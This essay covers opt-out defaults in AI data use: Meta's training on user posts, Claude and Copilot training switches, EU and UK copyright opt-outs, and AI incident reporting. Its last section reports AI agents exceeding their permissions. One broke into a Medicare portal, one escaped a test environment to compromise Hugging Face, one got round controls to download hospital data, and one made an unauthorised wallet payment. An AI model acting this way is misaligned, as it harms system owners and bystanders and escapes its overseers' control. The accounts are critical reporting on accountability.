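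Meta's AI training also affects people who have never used Facebook or Instagram. They can object through a separate form, which covers information Meta has collected from the public web or licensed from other companies. The Hamburg authority notes that this form asks for more details and for supporting documents, so objecting takes more work for non-users than for users.

The rules for chats with Meta's own AI were confusing. In May 2025 the Hamburg authority told users that they couldn't object to training on those chats, but by September the objection form that Pesch saw covered them. Private messages between friends stay out of the training data unless someone in the conversation, not necessarily the person who wrote them, shares them with Meta's AI.

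### The Cologne ruling

The Cologne court accepted that building and selling a conversational assistant was a legitimate interest. According to a summary by the law firm Taylor Wessing, it also accepted that Meta needed the data, because Meta had credibly shown that it considered alternatives such as synthetic data and found them less suitable. The judges pointed out that the EU's AI Act recognises that developers need very large amounts of data.

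Several facts counted in Meta's favour when the court weighed its interest against those of its users. Meta had removed direct identifiers such as names and phone numbers. It used only posts that anyone could already read, so the court thought a model would do limited harm by repeating them. Users could expect posts made after 26 June 2024 to be used for training, because Meta had told them so. Users also had an effective right to object before training began.

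The argument from users' expectations is weak for posts made before June 2024, which Meta also used. The court doubted that a general line in a privacy policy would normally be enough, since people seldom notice one. Taylor Wessing stresses that other companies can't treat the ruling as general permission.

Pesch first criticizes the evidence. The court decided in urgent proceedings, relying partly on a Meta product director's informal statements and a one-page press release from the Irish authority that cited no provision of the GDPR. According to Pesch, the judges suggested at the hearing that Meta wait two or three months, and Meta refused. This account relies on two people who attended, one from the consumer association's side, and on the official minutes, which record little of the discussion.

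Pesch also argues that the judges misjudged the risk. They did not discuss that Meta was training Llama, a general-purpose model that can be built into many kinds of products. Researchers have extracted passages of training text from Llama and similar models. Pesch further objects that the GDPR doesn't permit using sensitive data, such as health information, on the basis of legitimate interest alone.

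The most serious problem with an opt-out rule is that some people can't opt out. The court treated the right to object as a protection for those affected, but it doesn't protect someone who appears in a friend's photo or a child who gave a false age to open an adult account. The fact that these posts were public partly answers this criticism, but it is a weaker answer for the person in the photo, who didn't make it public.

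The ruling settled only whether to stop the training in advance, and a full trial could reach a different result. Pesch concedes that Meta gave its users more control than some rivals. Users of X mostly found out from a viral post that the company was training its Grok model on their tweets by default, and LinkedIn reportedly began training on its users' data before updating its policy.

### What Meta's users knew and wanted

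If a right to object helps justify training without consent, it matters how many people knew about the training. noyb (2025) commissioned the Gallup Institute to survey 1,000 Meta users in Germany, and published the results in August. Only 7% wanted Meta to use their data for AI, and 27% had not heard of its plans. About 40% of Instagram users remembered the in-app notification, and 39% of Facebook users remembered the email. The share who remembered being told by Meta rose with age, from 21% of those aged 16 to 30 to 48% of those over 60.

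These results call for caution because they come from a campaign group that was considering a class action against Meta. People also forget notices they have read, so the share who saw one was probably higher than 40%. The estimate by noyb that at least 68 million people in the EU had never heard of the change is shaky too. To reach it, noyb assumes that the whole EU resembles Germany, and 27% of the 274 million users it mentions would be 74 million.

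Not wanting something is different from opposing it, and some of the remaining 93% may not have minded. Suppose that 66% of users were opposed, and that opponents were no more or less likely than anyone else to have heard of the plans. Then the share who were opposed but had not heard was:

0.66 × 0.27 ≈ 0.18

On those assumptions, almost a fifth of all users were against the training and had no chance to say so. The true figure could be lower, because people who care about privacy are more likely to follow news about it. It could not be higher than 27%, the share of users who hadn't heard about the plans. In the formula from the first section, p would be 0.66 and n 0.73, so effective objectors could make up at most 48% of users, even if every opponent who had heard about the plans understood them, filled in the form and got a result in time. If opponents had relied only on Meta's own notices,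 at the rate users remembered them, the limit would have been about 26%. News coverage and campaigning made up much of the difference, and noyb points out that a less famous company would attract less of both.

The results do not include how many people objected, so the rest of the formula can't be filled in. If 10% of users had objected, then on the same assumptions only about one in five of the opponents who had heard of the plans (0.10 / 0.48) would have managed to object. A rate close to 48% would mean that the form worked well for nearly all of those opponents.

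noyb treats the survey as evidence about the law as well, because what users can reasonably expect is part of the legitimate interest test. On that question the results are more mixed than noyb suggests. A person can expect something and dislike it, and 73% of these users had heard what Meta was going to do. The survey is much better evidence that Meta's users would have said no if it had asked them.

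### Anthropic and GitHub

Anthropic previously trained on conversations with Claude only if users switched this on. Under a new privacy policy, it could train on them unless users switched this off, as Wheeler (2025) recorded in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* for Open Terms Archive, a project that tracks changes to online terms. Anthropic emailed its users about the change in August 2025, and Wheeler gives 25 September as the date it took effect. Existing users had to choose before they could continue, but the switch was already set to "on".

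Anthropic required users to make a choice, but presetting the switch can make this arrangement work like an opt-out rule. Users had to see the question to keep using Claude, but anyone who pressed the button just to get back to work agreed without making a decision. The health survey experiment showed that a preset can sway many people even when changing it takes one click, so an unset switch would have given Anthropic better evidence of what its users wanted.

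Allowing training through the same switch also meant accepting a longer retention period, so someone who was happy to help improve Claude could not refuse to have their chats stored for longer. Wheeler notes that even with the switch off, Anthropic may still process conversations that it flags for safety review or that users report through its feedback tools. There is a reasonable case for that exception, since a person trying to misuse the system could otherwise avoid scrutiny by opting out.

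GitHub gave people 30 days' notice before it began using data from its AI coding assistant, Copilot, for training in April 2026. It set the option to "on" without requiring users to choose, so those who missed the notice were included by default. Programmers may be better than most people at finding the setting, but they first have to know that something has changed.

| | Meta | Anthropic | GitHub |
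|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the change | May 2025 | September 2025 | April 2026 |
| Data concerned | Public posts and chats with Meta's AI | Conversations with Claude | Use of Copilot |
| Did users have to answer before continuing? | No | Yes, with the switch preset to "on" | No |
| Result of ignoring the notice | Training goes ahead | The user can't continue without responding | Training goes ahead |

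This data also includes other people's information. A user may tell a chatbot about a sister's illness, or show a coding assistant a file that a colleague wrote, and the sister and the colleague have no setting to opt that information out of training.

Anthropic and GitHub both exempted their business customers, probably because of the law and those customers' bargaining power. EU law distinguishes a controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, from a processor, which handles it on the controller's behalf. A company that buys an AI service for its staff is normally the controller, and its contract requires the provider to follow its instructions. A provider that used the data to train its own models would be pursuing its own purpose and would need a separate legal basis. Business customers also have trade secrets to protect and confidentiality agreements with their own clients.

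Large companies are better placed than individual subscribers to refuse training on their data. They have lawyers who read new terms, and when one cancels a contract, the provider loses thousands of users at once, whereas losing a single subscriber costs it very little. An employer that negotiates a contract barring such training objects on behalf of its whole staff. Employees who do the same work on a personal account lose that protection and have to find the opt-out setting themselves.

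The exemption shows that both companies could offer their services without training on every customer's data. It doesn't prove that individuals would have won the same terms if they could have bargained together, since business data carries legal risks that personal chats may not.

### The proposed EU rule on AI training

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU data law. It would have added Article 88c to the GDPR, confirming that companies can rely on legitimate interest to develop and run AI systems. According to a paper from the Council of the EU, the proposed safeguards included better transparency and an unconditional right to object, so a person could refuse without giving reasons and the company could not override the refusal.

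In a joint opinion in February 2026, the EU's data protection regulators said they saw no need for the new article. They asked for clearer rules on the balancing test and the right to object if lawmakers kept the article, according to *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*, a summary of the negotiating positions.

The member states then removed the article. Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), an April note explaining the change, argues that the article would add no certainty because regulators had already confirmed that AI developers could use legitimate interest. Some governments also worried about singling out one technology in a law meant to cover all technologies, and about seeming to rank legitimate interest above the other legal bases. The note adds that an unconditional right to object might be technically hard to implement. Meta's form suggests one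 possible difficulty, which is that a developer can leave a person's posts out of the next training run but can't remove them from a finished model.

Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* overstated this by reporting it as a final rejection of such training, since companies could still rely on legitimate interest. By May the Council's draft even mentioned AI in a recital, an explanatory passage that guides how courts read a law but does not bind them as its articles do.

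The article reappeared in September, when noyb's *KI* (2026) published a leaked draft from Ireland, which had taken over the Council's rotating presidency in July. *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) reported that some governments pressed for a right to object and that the next draft referred to Article 21. The governments' ambassadors agreed on the Council's position on 21 October 2026. It became public the next day as document 14756/26, according to *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026). The article is now called 88bis.

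| Version | Provision on AI training | Right to object |
|---|---|---|
| Current GDPR | None specific to AI; companies can use legitimate interest if they pass the test | Conditional |
| Commission proposal, November 2025 | Article 88c confirms that legitimate interest can cover AI | Unconditional |
| Council drafts, spring 2026 | No article; a recital by May | Conditional |
| Council position, October 2026 | Article 88bis confirms that legitimate interest can cover AI | Conditional, under Article 21 |

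noyb's *AI* (2026) describes the October text as making almost any use of personal data for AI automatically lawful. On this reading, the reference to Article 21 adds nothing, because the right to object already exists. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), a German guide to the changes, by contrast points out that the balancing test remains, since it is part of the definition of legitimate interest. According to KIberblick, the right to object would also apply to every use of personal data for AI, whatever its legal basis. That would be a modest extension, because Article 21 currently covers data that a company uses on the basis of legitimate interest but not, for example, data it uses under a contract.

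KIberblick's reading seems closer to the text, but noyb's worry has some merit. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, made the point more carefully, warning that such an article could be read as creating a presumption that training is legal, and could make the right to object ineffective. A regulator will find it harder to stop a company once the law mentions the company's activity as an example of what legitimate interest allows.

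For users, the biggest change from the Commission's version is that they could be asked to justify an objection. An unconditional right requires no reason, but under Article 21 a company could ask what is special about the person's situation, and someone who simply dislikes having their data used for training may have no answer. Meta doesn't ask for reasons, and a company that wants to benefit from the Cologne ruling has a motive to make objecting easy, but the Council's text would leave this to each company.

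### The case for letting training go ahead

Supporters of the article mainly want legal certainty. ICLE, an American research centre that generally argues against heavy regulation, welcomed the Commission's version because it would confirm that developers may rely on legitimate interest, subject to safeguards and an unconditional right to object. Barczentewicz (2026), in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, described this as a bargain in which developers would get a clearer legal basis and the public a stronger right to refuse. The Council deleted the article in the spring, removing both benefits.

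Meta's experience partly supports this argument. The Irish authority asked Meta to stop in 2024 and let it proceed in 2025. According to the people Pesch spoke to, the Hamburg authority said at the Cologne hearing that it would try to halt the training in Germany, then dropped the idea five days later. A smaller company without Meta's lawyers might not risk starting. The Council answers in its April note that regulators have already settled the main question, but Barczentewicz thinks their guidance leaves too much to each authority's discretion.

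The October text looks lopsided compared with Barczentewicz's bargain. It restores much of what developers wanted, though they still have to pass the balancing test, but it does not restore the public's unconditional right to object.

The other main argument is about data quality. Meta said in 2024 that it wanted its AI to reflect the languages, cultures and history of Europeans. If it had waited for people to agree, it would probably have got posts from only a small, unrepresentative group. In noyb's survey, 10% of men wanted Meta to use their data, but only 4% of women did. If exactly those people had signed up, and Meta had equal numbers of male and female users, about 71% of contributors would have been men.

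An opt-in rule could still have drawn many contributors. If the German figure of 7% held across the EU, around 19 million people would be willing to take part. But the cookie-banner experiments showed that willing people don't always act, and the loss of data could be serious for languages with few speakers. An opt-out rule avoids most of this loss because few people have to act.

Opt-out data is also biased. Older people were more than twice as likely as the youngest group to remember Meta's notices, so their posts may be more likely to be missing from the training data. This bias is probably smaller than the one under opt-in, as long as few people object. The data is therefore most representative when the fewest people object, which gives a company that wants representative data a reason not to publicize the objection form widely.

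Pesch doubts that anyone, including Meta, knew whether training on social media posts would make Llama substantially better. The Cologne court accepted without detailed scrutiny Meta's statement that synthetic data would not work as well. Spain's government has asked that companies continue to justify any use of real people's data for training, and to anonymise that data, which would put more of the work on the developer.

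### Where Parliament stands

The Council's text is not law, and negotiations on a final version can't begin until the European Parliament has its own position, which Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects in February 2027. Rudl also reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's text, while noyb lists Germany among supporters of the AI article. Both may be right, because Germany objected largely to other parts of the package, such as the protection of trade secrets, and had wanted to loosen the rules on AI even further.

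Two members of the European Parliament share responsibility for the Digital Omnibus, and they disagree. Marina Kaljurand, a Social Democrat from Estonia, has said she will accept no compromises on data protection. Aura Salla, from the centre-right European People's Party, argues that Europe will never have leading technology companies unless it allows them to use data. According to MLex's *Stronger privacy safeguards proposed for EU Digital Omnibus*, their draft report would strengthen privacy protections, but EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus is going on summer break* notes that it leaves some issues open because the political groups could not agree. Other members have since proposed more than 1,500 amendments.

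## Copyright and the right to opt out of AI training

Copyright's default is the opposite of the one Meta used for its users' posts. Anyone who wants to copy a novel, a song or a photograph normally needs permission from the rights holder, who may be the creator or a company such as a publisher.

Copyright protects an author's expression but not facts or ideas, so a person may read an article and repeat what they learned. AI training raises a copyright question because developers copy the works they train on. According to the UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), they copy works when they download a dataset and may copy them again when they convert it into a form the model can process. In Britain they need a licence for these copies unless an exception applies. International treaties allow countries to make exceptions only if they pass the three-step test,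 which limits them to special cases that do not conflict with the normal exploitation of a work or unreasonably harm the rights holder.

Since 2019, EU copyright law has had two exceptions for text and data mining, which means analysing digital material automatically to find patterns, trends and other information. One covers scientific research, and rights holders can't opt out of it. The other, Article 4 of the 2019 copyright directive, covers mining for any purpose, including commercial use, by anyone with lawful access to the work. Rights holders can opt out of this exception by reserving their works. For data mining, Article 4 therefore replaces copyright's usual opt-in rule with an opt-out rule.

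European courts have so far treated AI training as a form of data mining, according to Open Future's *LAION Round 2* (2025). Maciej Szpunar, an Advocate General who advises the EU's Court of Justice, took a similar view in November 2026. He concluded in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) that training involves copying and that applying the data-mining exception to it is compatible with the three-step test, though he called some of his views on training provisional.

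### What a reservation requires

For works on the internet, a reservation has to be machine-readable, so that software collecting pages can detect it. The most widely used method is robots.txt, a text file that a website's owner places at the root of the site. It names crawlers and lists the pages they should stay out of. Only someone who controls the website can edit the file. An illustrator with her own site can do so, but if she sells through an agency or posts on a social network, she depends on that company to reserve her work or give her a setting to do so herself.

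The owner could tell every crawler to stay away, but that would include search engines, and most people who sell work online need to appear in search results. Otherwise, the owner has to name each AI crawler and update the list whenever a company launches a new one. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops technical standards for the internet, is working on a signal that would cover a whole category of use, such as AI training. When the UK government published its report in March 2026, the task force had not agreed on how to treat chatbots that look up web pages to answer a question.

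Even a perfect robots.txt file protects a work at only one location, so it has no effect on copies that customers, fans or pirates have posted elsewhere. Rights holders can also put a reservation in a file's metadata, the descriptive information stored inside it, which should travel with each copy. But social media platforms often strip metadata from uploads, and the Association of Photographers told the UK government that anyone can edit metadata. A central register of reserved works would avoid both problems if developers checked it.

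| Method | Who can use it | What it covers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| robots.txt | Whoever controls the website | Pages on that site | Owners must keep up with new crawlers |
| Metadata | Whoever prepares the file | Copies that keep the metadata | Platforms often remove it |
| Central register | Any rights holder who registers | The work itself, wherever it appears | The European Commission is still studying whether it is feasible |

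A crawler can also ignore all of these signals. The News Media Association, which represents British publishers, complained that some AI developers disguise their crawlers as human readers. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to following robots.txt. In July 2025, Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites, began blocking AI crawlers by default, so developers have to ask for permission. The UK government cites an estimate that 79% of top news sites now use some protection against AI scraping, although only a minority of websites overall are fully protected.

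### Kneschke v LAION

A German case shows how a clear objection can fail because of its form. In 2021 LAION, a non-profit research organisation, was building a public dataset of over 5.85 billion image-text pairs for training image models. The dataset includes a picture by the photographer Robert Kneschke. According to Hogan Lovells' *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V*, LAION downloaded the picture from the website of a stock photo agency that prohibited automated downloading and scraping.

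Kneschke sued LAION and lost in September 2024, when the Hamburg Regional Court ruled that the exception for scientific research covered LAION, though it thought the agency's notice was probably a valid reservation against other mining. Hamburg's Higher Regional Court dismissed his appeal on 10 December 2025. Grünecker's *AI and Copyright* explains that the notice could in principle have protected Kneschke, but the higher court held it invalid because the agency had written it in ordinary language. The notice also didn't mention data mining by name, so software would have had to determine whether the ban included it.

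In this case the agency had considered scraping, decided not to allow it and said so on a public page that any reader would have understood. The objection failed because the law did not oblige LAION to heed it in that form.

There is a good practical reason to require machine-readable signals, since checking LAION's images by hand at one second each would have taken about 185 years. But the court was ruling on the technology of 2021. Wolters Kluwer's *LAION Round 2* doubts that a court would reach the same result on identical facts from 2025, because language models can now extract meaning from ordinary text. A developer that sells contract-reading software would find it awkward to argue that its crawler can't interpret a ban on scraping, but it could still argue that analysing every site's terms costs far more than reading a robots.txt file.

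The creator also bears the burden of proving that the reservation was machine-readable when the copying took place, according to ECIJA's *Germany* (2026). Kneschke would have needed evidence of how well software could read an agency's website several years earlier.

His claim would have failed even with a valid opt-out in robots.txt, because the appeal court agreed that LAION qualified for the research exception. The court did not decide whether companies that later train generative models on such a dataset can rely on data mining rules. LAION's dataset contains links to images, so those companies have to download the images themselves, and an opt-out in place by then could still count. The case is now before Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

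### The British proposal

In December 2024 the British government consulted on four options. It preferred a data mining exception much like the EU's, with an opt-out and new transparency rules. The other options were to leave the law unchanged, to require licences in all cases, or to create a broad exception with no opt-out.

The consultation closed in February 2025 with 11,520 responses. Only 3% of respondents, about 350, supported the government's preferred option, while 81% wanted licences in all cases and 10% wanted no change. Support was low even among the companies the proposal was meant to help. The figures do not measure public opinion, since most responses came from rights holders and the creative industries, and many repeated or built on template letters.

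Creators and developers made opposite predictions about the opt-out. The Creators' Rights Alliance, which represents writers, illustrators, photographers and others, said that individual creators with many works would find it impossible to reserve them all. On this view, nearly everything would stay available and the result would resemble the broad exception. Several AI developers expected that opting out could be made easy, that many rights holders would do it, and that developers would gain very little. The law's practical effect would therefore have depended on how hard it was to object, and the government admitted that it could not forecast this.

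Both predictions could have come true for different works. Suppose that large companies own 20 of every 100 works and reserve 90% of them, while small creators own the other 80 and reserve only 10%. With these invented figures, 26 works are reserved and a developer can use the other 74 without a licence. Those 74 include most of the small creators' work, but the developer still needs licences for most of the films, newspapers and bestsellers it wants.

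The UK government's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the impact assessment published with the report, lists the costs of an opt-out for rights holders. They would have to learn the system, reserve their rights, monitor whether crawlers complied, and pay for enforcement. This work would take a larger share of a small business's resources than a large one's. The assessment does not estimate these costs in money because the government thought the evidence was too limited. It also notes that a developer may have little reason to pay for a generic photograph if similar ones are free, which would make opting out less valuable to a photographer when many others have not.

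The proposal became caught up in a dispute over a data bill in Parliament. The two Houses passed the bill back and forth over copyright until the government agreed to publish a report and an economic assessment by 18 March 2026, according to Slaughter and May's *UK government opts out of its previously preferred proposal* (2026). On that day the government announced that it no longer preferred an exception with an opt-out. It did not choose another option, so existing law still applies and developers generally need permission to copy works in Britain.

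### The developers' case

Developers argue that the permission rule is unworkable for models that learn from billions of works. Much of the material on the web has no obvious owner, and a song or film may have several. Large companies can pay lawyers and license big archives, but a start-up may be able to do neither. Data mining also has many purposes besides producing text and pictures that compete with human work. The BioIndustry Association told the government that uncertainty over the terms for using datasets affects life sciences companies too, three-quarters of which are small or medium-sized.

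An opt-out would also burden developers if rights holders could use it at any time. OpenAI warned that it would have to check for new opt-outs before each training run, then remove the works and retrain. Developers prefer a signal that they check once, when they collect the data. That would burden them less, but it wouldn't help a creator who learns about the training afterwards, like the Facebook users who objected too late.

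The argument about competitiveness rests on the fact that copyright applies country by country. The Startup Coalition, which lobbies for British start-ups, said developers would train on British works whether or not the owners had opted out, and Britain would only lose the economic benefit. The government knows of no leading general-purpose model trained in a British data centre. British companies produced about 11% of the world's notable AI models in 2010–14, about 3% in 2020–24 and none in 2025.

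Copyright probably explains only part of that decline, since training also needs cheap energy and a lot of computing power. British AI start-ups that were thinking of relocating cited funding and access to a larger market as reasons more often than regulation. About 1% of British businesses said that copyright-related legal risks were preventing or delaying their use of AI.

The impact assessment compares worldwide revenue from selling training data, £2.2 billion, with total AI investment of £197 billion in 2024. The revenue is around 1% of the investment, which makes data look cheap. But developers currently take much of their data without paying, so the figure can't show what they would spend if they had to license everything.

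The case for the British copyright exception is also weaker if companies can already train in the United States, where they claim that the "fair use" doctrine allows it. A British opt-out rule would then give them little reason to move training to Britain. It would mainly help smaller firms that adapt existing models in Britain and can't easily do that work abroad.

### Characters in Sora 2

OpenAI released Sora 2, a video generator with its own app, at the end of September 2025. Users could make videos with well-known characters unless the owners had objected. According to *OpenAI's "Sora" Sparks Copyright and Fair Use Debate* (2025), published by a Harvard law journal, OpenAI told studios and talent agencies about this policy and gave rights holders a form for objecting. Rights holders had to list specific characters or flag individual videos, and could not use the form to opt out everything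 they owned.

eWeek's *OpenAI’s Sora 2 Will Not Recreate Your Copyrighted Character* pointed out that OpenAI itself had criticised opt-out rules for AI training as hard to implement. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because a company can block a named character in new videos more easily than it can remove that character from a trained model.

Videos of famous cartoon characters spread quickly, and agencies and studios warned their clients to opt out. In CNBC's *AI Sam Altman and the Sora copyright gamble* (2025), the Stanford law professor Mark Lemley said that OpenAI was exposing itself to many copyright lawsuits. On 3 October, days after the launch, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman promised to give rights holders more detailed control over characters. Piracy Monitor's *Warned against uncontrolled infringement* quotes him describing this as "similar to the opt-in model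 for likeness", which Sora already applied to the faces of real people.

Altman's promise applied to the characters that users could put in their videos, and did not give rights holders a new way to keep their work out of OpenAI's training data. Disney, one of the largest owners of characters, at first faced an opt-out form, but within a few months it had negotiated a licensing deal with OpenAI. The UK government's impact assessment cites the deal as an example of a licence that allows an AI company to use the owner's material in its outputs.

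### Why organised creators succeeded

The British campaign and the studios won by objecting to the default itself. An illustrator who edits her robots.txt file protects only her own website, but when organisations persuade a government to drop an opt-out exception, every illustrator in the country keeps the protection of the old rule without having to object individually. That includes illustrators who never heard of the proposal.

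The creative industries had advantages that Meta's users lacked. Their businesses knew they had money at stake and already had trade bodies with staff to follow government consultations. Those bodies acted as representative objectors, sending out template letters that explained the proposal and let people object in a few minutes. Famous musicians such as Paul McCartney and Elton John attracted publicity. The campaigners were also defending existing law, and the data bill gave sympathetic members of the House of Lords a way to pressure ministers. In the Sora dispute, the studios could threaten to sue and had characters that OpenAI might want to license.

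Small creators in Britain gained the same legal default as large companies, but they are less able to enforce it. Most have trouble even finding out whether their work has been used. The impact assessment cites a survey of artists in which 22% said that developers had used their work for AI training and 63% didn't know. Those who find out still have to prove it and pay for a lawsuit that may cost more than they could recover.

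Even a company as large as Getty Images lost when it sued Stability AI over the image generator Stable Diffusion. In 2025 the High Court rejected Getty's claim that importing the model, which was trained abroad, infringed its copyright. The judge accepted that a model could in principle be an infringing copy but found no evidence that this one contained Getty's pictures. Keeping the permission rule in Britain therefore gives creators limited protection against training in other countries.

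The licensing market also favours large rights holders. The UK government counted about 14 major deals in 2024 with content providers that had a British parent company, all made by four American AI companies. However, the Independent Publishers' Guild reported that 39% of its members had licensed content to AI companies or were discussing it. It is often unclear whether freelancers whose work is included in a deal are paid, and the Creators' Rights Alliance expected any payments to individuals to be very small.

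Sora's form was harder on small creators too. OpenAI contacted studios and agencies directly, while an independent cartoonist presumably had to learn about the policy from the news. An opt-in rule should remove that disadvantage, but only if OpenAI can recognise characters that nobody has registered. A filter built around a list of famous names would not protect the cartoonist in practice, despite the cartoonist's right to be asked.

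### Later decisions in 2026

The EU's Court of Justice may not settle the training question soon. In *Like Company v Google*, a Hungarian publisher complains that Google used its articles for the Gemini chatbot. Advocate General Szpunar advised the court to reject the questions about training as inadmissible because there was no evidence that Google had trained Gemini's models on these articles, according to the court's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026). But he concluded that a chatbot may infringe publishers' rights in some circumstances when it retrieves and reuses articles to answer questions. The court does not have to follow his advice.

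In Britain, Getty took its case to the Court of Appeal in November, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*. The government has promised a review of how creators can control their work online. In *Protect creators' rights*, a petition to Parliament with over 10,000 signatures, Phelan asked for a law requiring developers to disclose the works they train on. Disclosure would help creators with the first step of an objection by showing them whether their work was used. Ministers replied in August only that the review would look at best practice on transparency. According to the House of Commons' *AI and copyright* (2026), Caroline Dinenage, chair of the Commons culture committee, was still asking in October when the review would appear and which minister was responsible for the subject.

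Rights holders may also have to defend the same default more than once. Australia announced in October 2025 that it would not introduce a data mining exception. A year later, IBTimes UK's *Australia Weighs the AI Copyright Exemption Britain Scrapped* (2026) described a leaked government plan for an opt-out rule. All 23 members of Britain's Creators' Rights Alliance signed a letter urging the Australian government to drop the plan.

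## Reporting AI incidents: who has to notice

Creators who want to keep their work out of AI training often can't tell whether a developer has already used it. Outsiders have a similar problem when an AI system causes harm or gains unauthorized access to another system, because the developer usually has the best record of what happened, and sometimes the only one. People can't object to an incident they don't know about, so their ability to object depends heavily on whether the developer is required to tell them.

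### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 OpenAI set an AI agent to research medical spending. An agent is a system that carries out a task by itself, using tools such as a web browser. This one was an internal model without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public products, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). It tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

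The agent had found a way to run commands on the portal's server without an account or password. It read parts of the server's internal files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records or personal information. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reported that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese later called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

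The public knows the sequence of events in some detail because Senator Fatima Payman asked for the correspondence, and the government released almost 100 pages of it in November. The dates below come from those documents and Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026).

| Date in Australia | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
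| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff read the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness and tell the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber security agency | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office has heard by now | 92 |
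| 22 September | Services Australia first asks OpenAI for details | 95 |

Apparently nobody knew about the Medicare breach for the first 54 days. OpenAI found it only when it reviewed billions of agent runs, after another of its agents had caused an incident in July. *Autonomous AI and unauthorised access*, by the law firm Sparke Helmore, describes how that agent escaped its test environment and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Without that incident, the Medicare breach might have gone unnoticed for much longer. Services Australia ran the portal and hadn't spotted the intrusion either, so it is hard to share the confidence of the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, that the country has "really good cybersecurity protections".

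Australia remained unaware of the breach for the next 29 days, although OpenAI knew about it. OpenAI said it had wanted to finish investigating and give the agencies a full account, but conceded it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. Marles met OpenAI's Sam Altman in early September and later said Altman had not mentioned the breach.

OpenAI's eventual notice was easy to overlook. It sent five paragraphs about a "security vulnerability" to an inbox that Services Australia keeps for tip-offs from the public. Staff checked that inbox once a day and read the message about 35 hours after it arrived. They then spent several days confirming that the weakness was real, and the prime minister's office took nine days to hear about it. Some of this delay was the government's fault. But an email to a general inbox relies on whoever opens it to recognise a serious incident. OpenAI already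 knew how serious this one was and could have telephoned the national cyber security agency.

### Whether OpenAI had to tell anyone

No Australian law clearly required OpenAI to report what its agent had done. Under Australia's privacy law, an organisation that holds personal information must notify the regulator and the people concerned if a breach is likely to cause serious harm. Services Australia held the data here, and there was no sign that the agent had taken any personal information. Operators of critical infrastructure must report cyber attacks on their own systems. Businesses with a turnover of at least A$3 million must tell the government within 72 hours if they pay a ransom to hackers, as the consultancy Protiviti (2026) explains.

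All of these duties fall on the victim of an attack. That makes sense when the attacker is a criminal who would never report it, but OpenAI is a known company that keeps logs of what its agents do. It was better able than Services Australia to notice the breach, and could have reported it easily. The duty to notify should have been OpenAI's under the least-cost reasoning that Calabresi and Melamed applied to accidents.

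iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* describes a proposal to let the agency force other organisations to quickly disclose breaches involving government identifiers, such as Medicare numbers. This power would not close the gap, because it too would apply to organisations that hackers have attacked, not to a developer whose own agent did the hacking.

### Australia's response

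Before the breach, the government had planned to rely on existing laws for AI. *Keep Australians safe*, from the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, sets out that policy. Each regulator looks for AI harms in its own field, and a new AI Safety Institute monitors and tests the technology. None of those regulators could watch OpenAI's internal training runs.

The government ordered a rapid review in September and announced its response on 10 November. It accepted all 18 recommendations and promised a new AI safety regulator with power to penalise companies that fail to report incidents "rapidly". It kept the full review secret, and Albanese suggested that national security was the reason.

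The recommendation is only that the government "consider" mandatory reporting with a deadline, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). Some news coverage treated mandatory reporting as settled, including The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026). Ministers have gone further than the recommendation in public, so some kind of duty seems likely, but it needs legislation, which they plan to introduce in 2027. The government has yet to say which incidents a company would have to report, or how quickly.

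Australia is considering six obligations for AI companies, including one to notify the government of incidents. None would require companies to tell the people affected. If an AI agent ever gained access to patient records, patients would still depend on the hospital or agency that held the records to tell them.

The review also recommended considering a criminal offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent their models from causing harm. OpenAI will not face criminal penalties over the breach. When reporters asked whether the June incident would have broken the proposed laws, Albanese did not answer directly.

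### What OpenAI chooses to publish

On 16 September, six days after the email to Services Australia, OpenAI published six reports of misbehaviour by its models and promised to disclose such cases more systematically. Its framework covers unauthorised actions, attempts to evade oversight and unapproved coordination between AI systems, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*. By mid-October the company had published 19 cases. Forlini's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) notes that most dated from May or June, and that OpenAI did not discover or disclose them until months later.

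This is more than the law required, and some of the reports are unflattering. In one, a model downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website after getting round the controls that had first blocked it. The question of whether this was ethical appears repeatedly in its written reasoning. In another, a model found somebody else's cryptocurrency wallet and made an unauthorised payment from it, having reasoned that the money was "effectively abandoned". The payment was made in June, and OpenAI discovered it in September.

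OpenAI still decides what counts as an incident, how serious it was, when to publish it and how much to reveal. It did not name the government website in the hospital bed case, and did not immediately respond when Forlini asked for the name. OpenAI may have privately told whoever runs the site, but everyone else who relies on it can't tell that the report concerns them. The owner of the wallet is even less likely to find out, unless they notice the missing money and happen to read the report on OpenAI's website.

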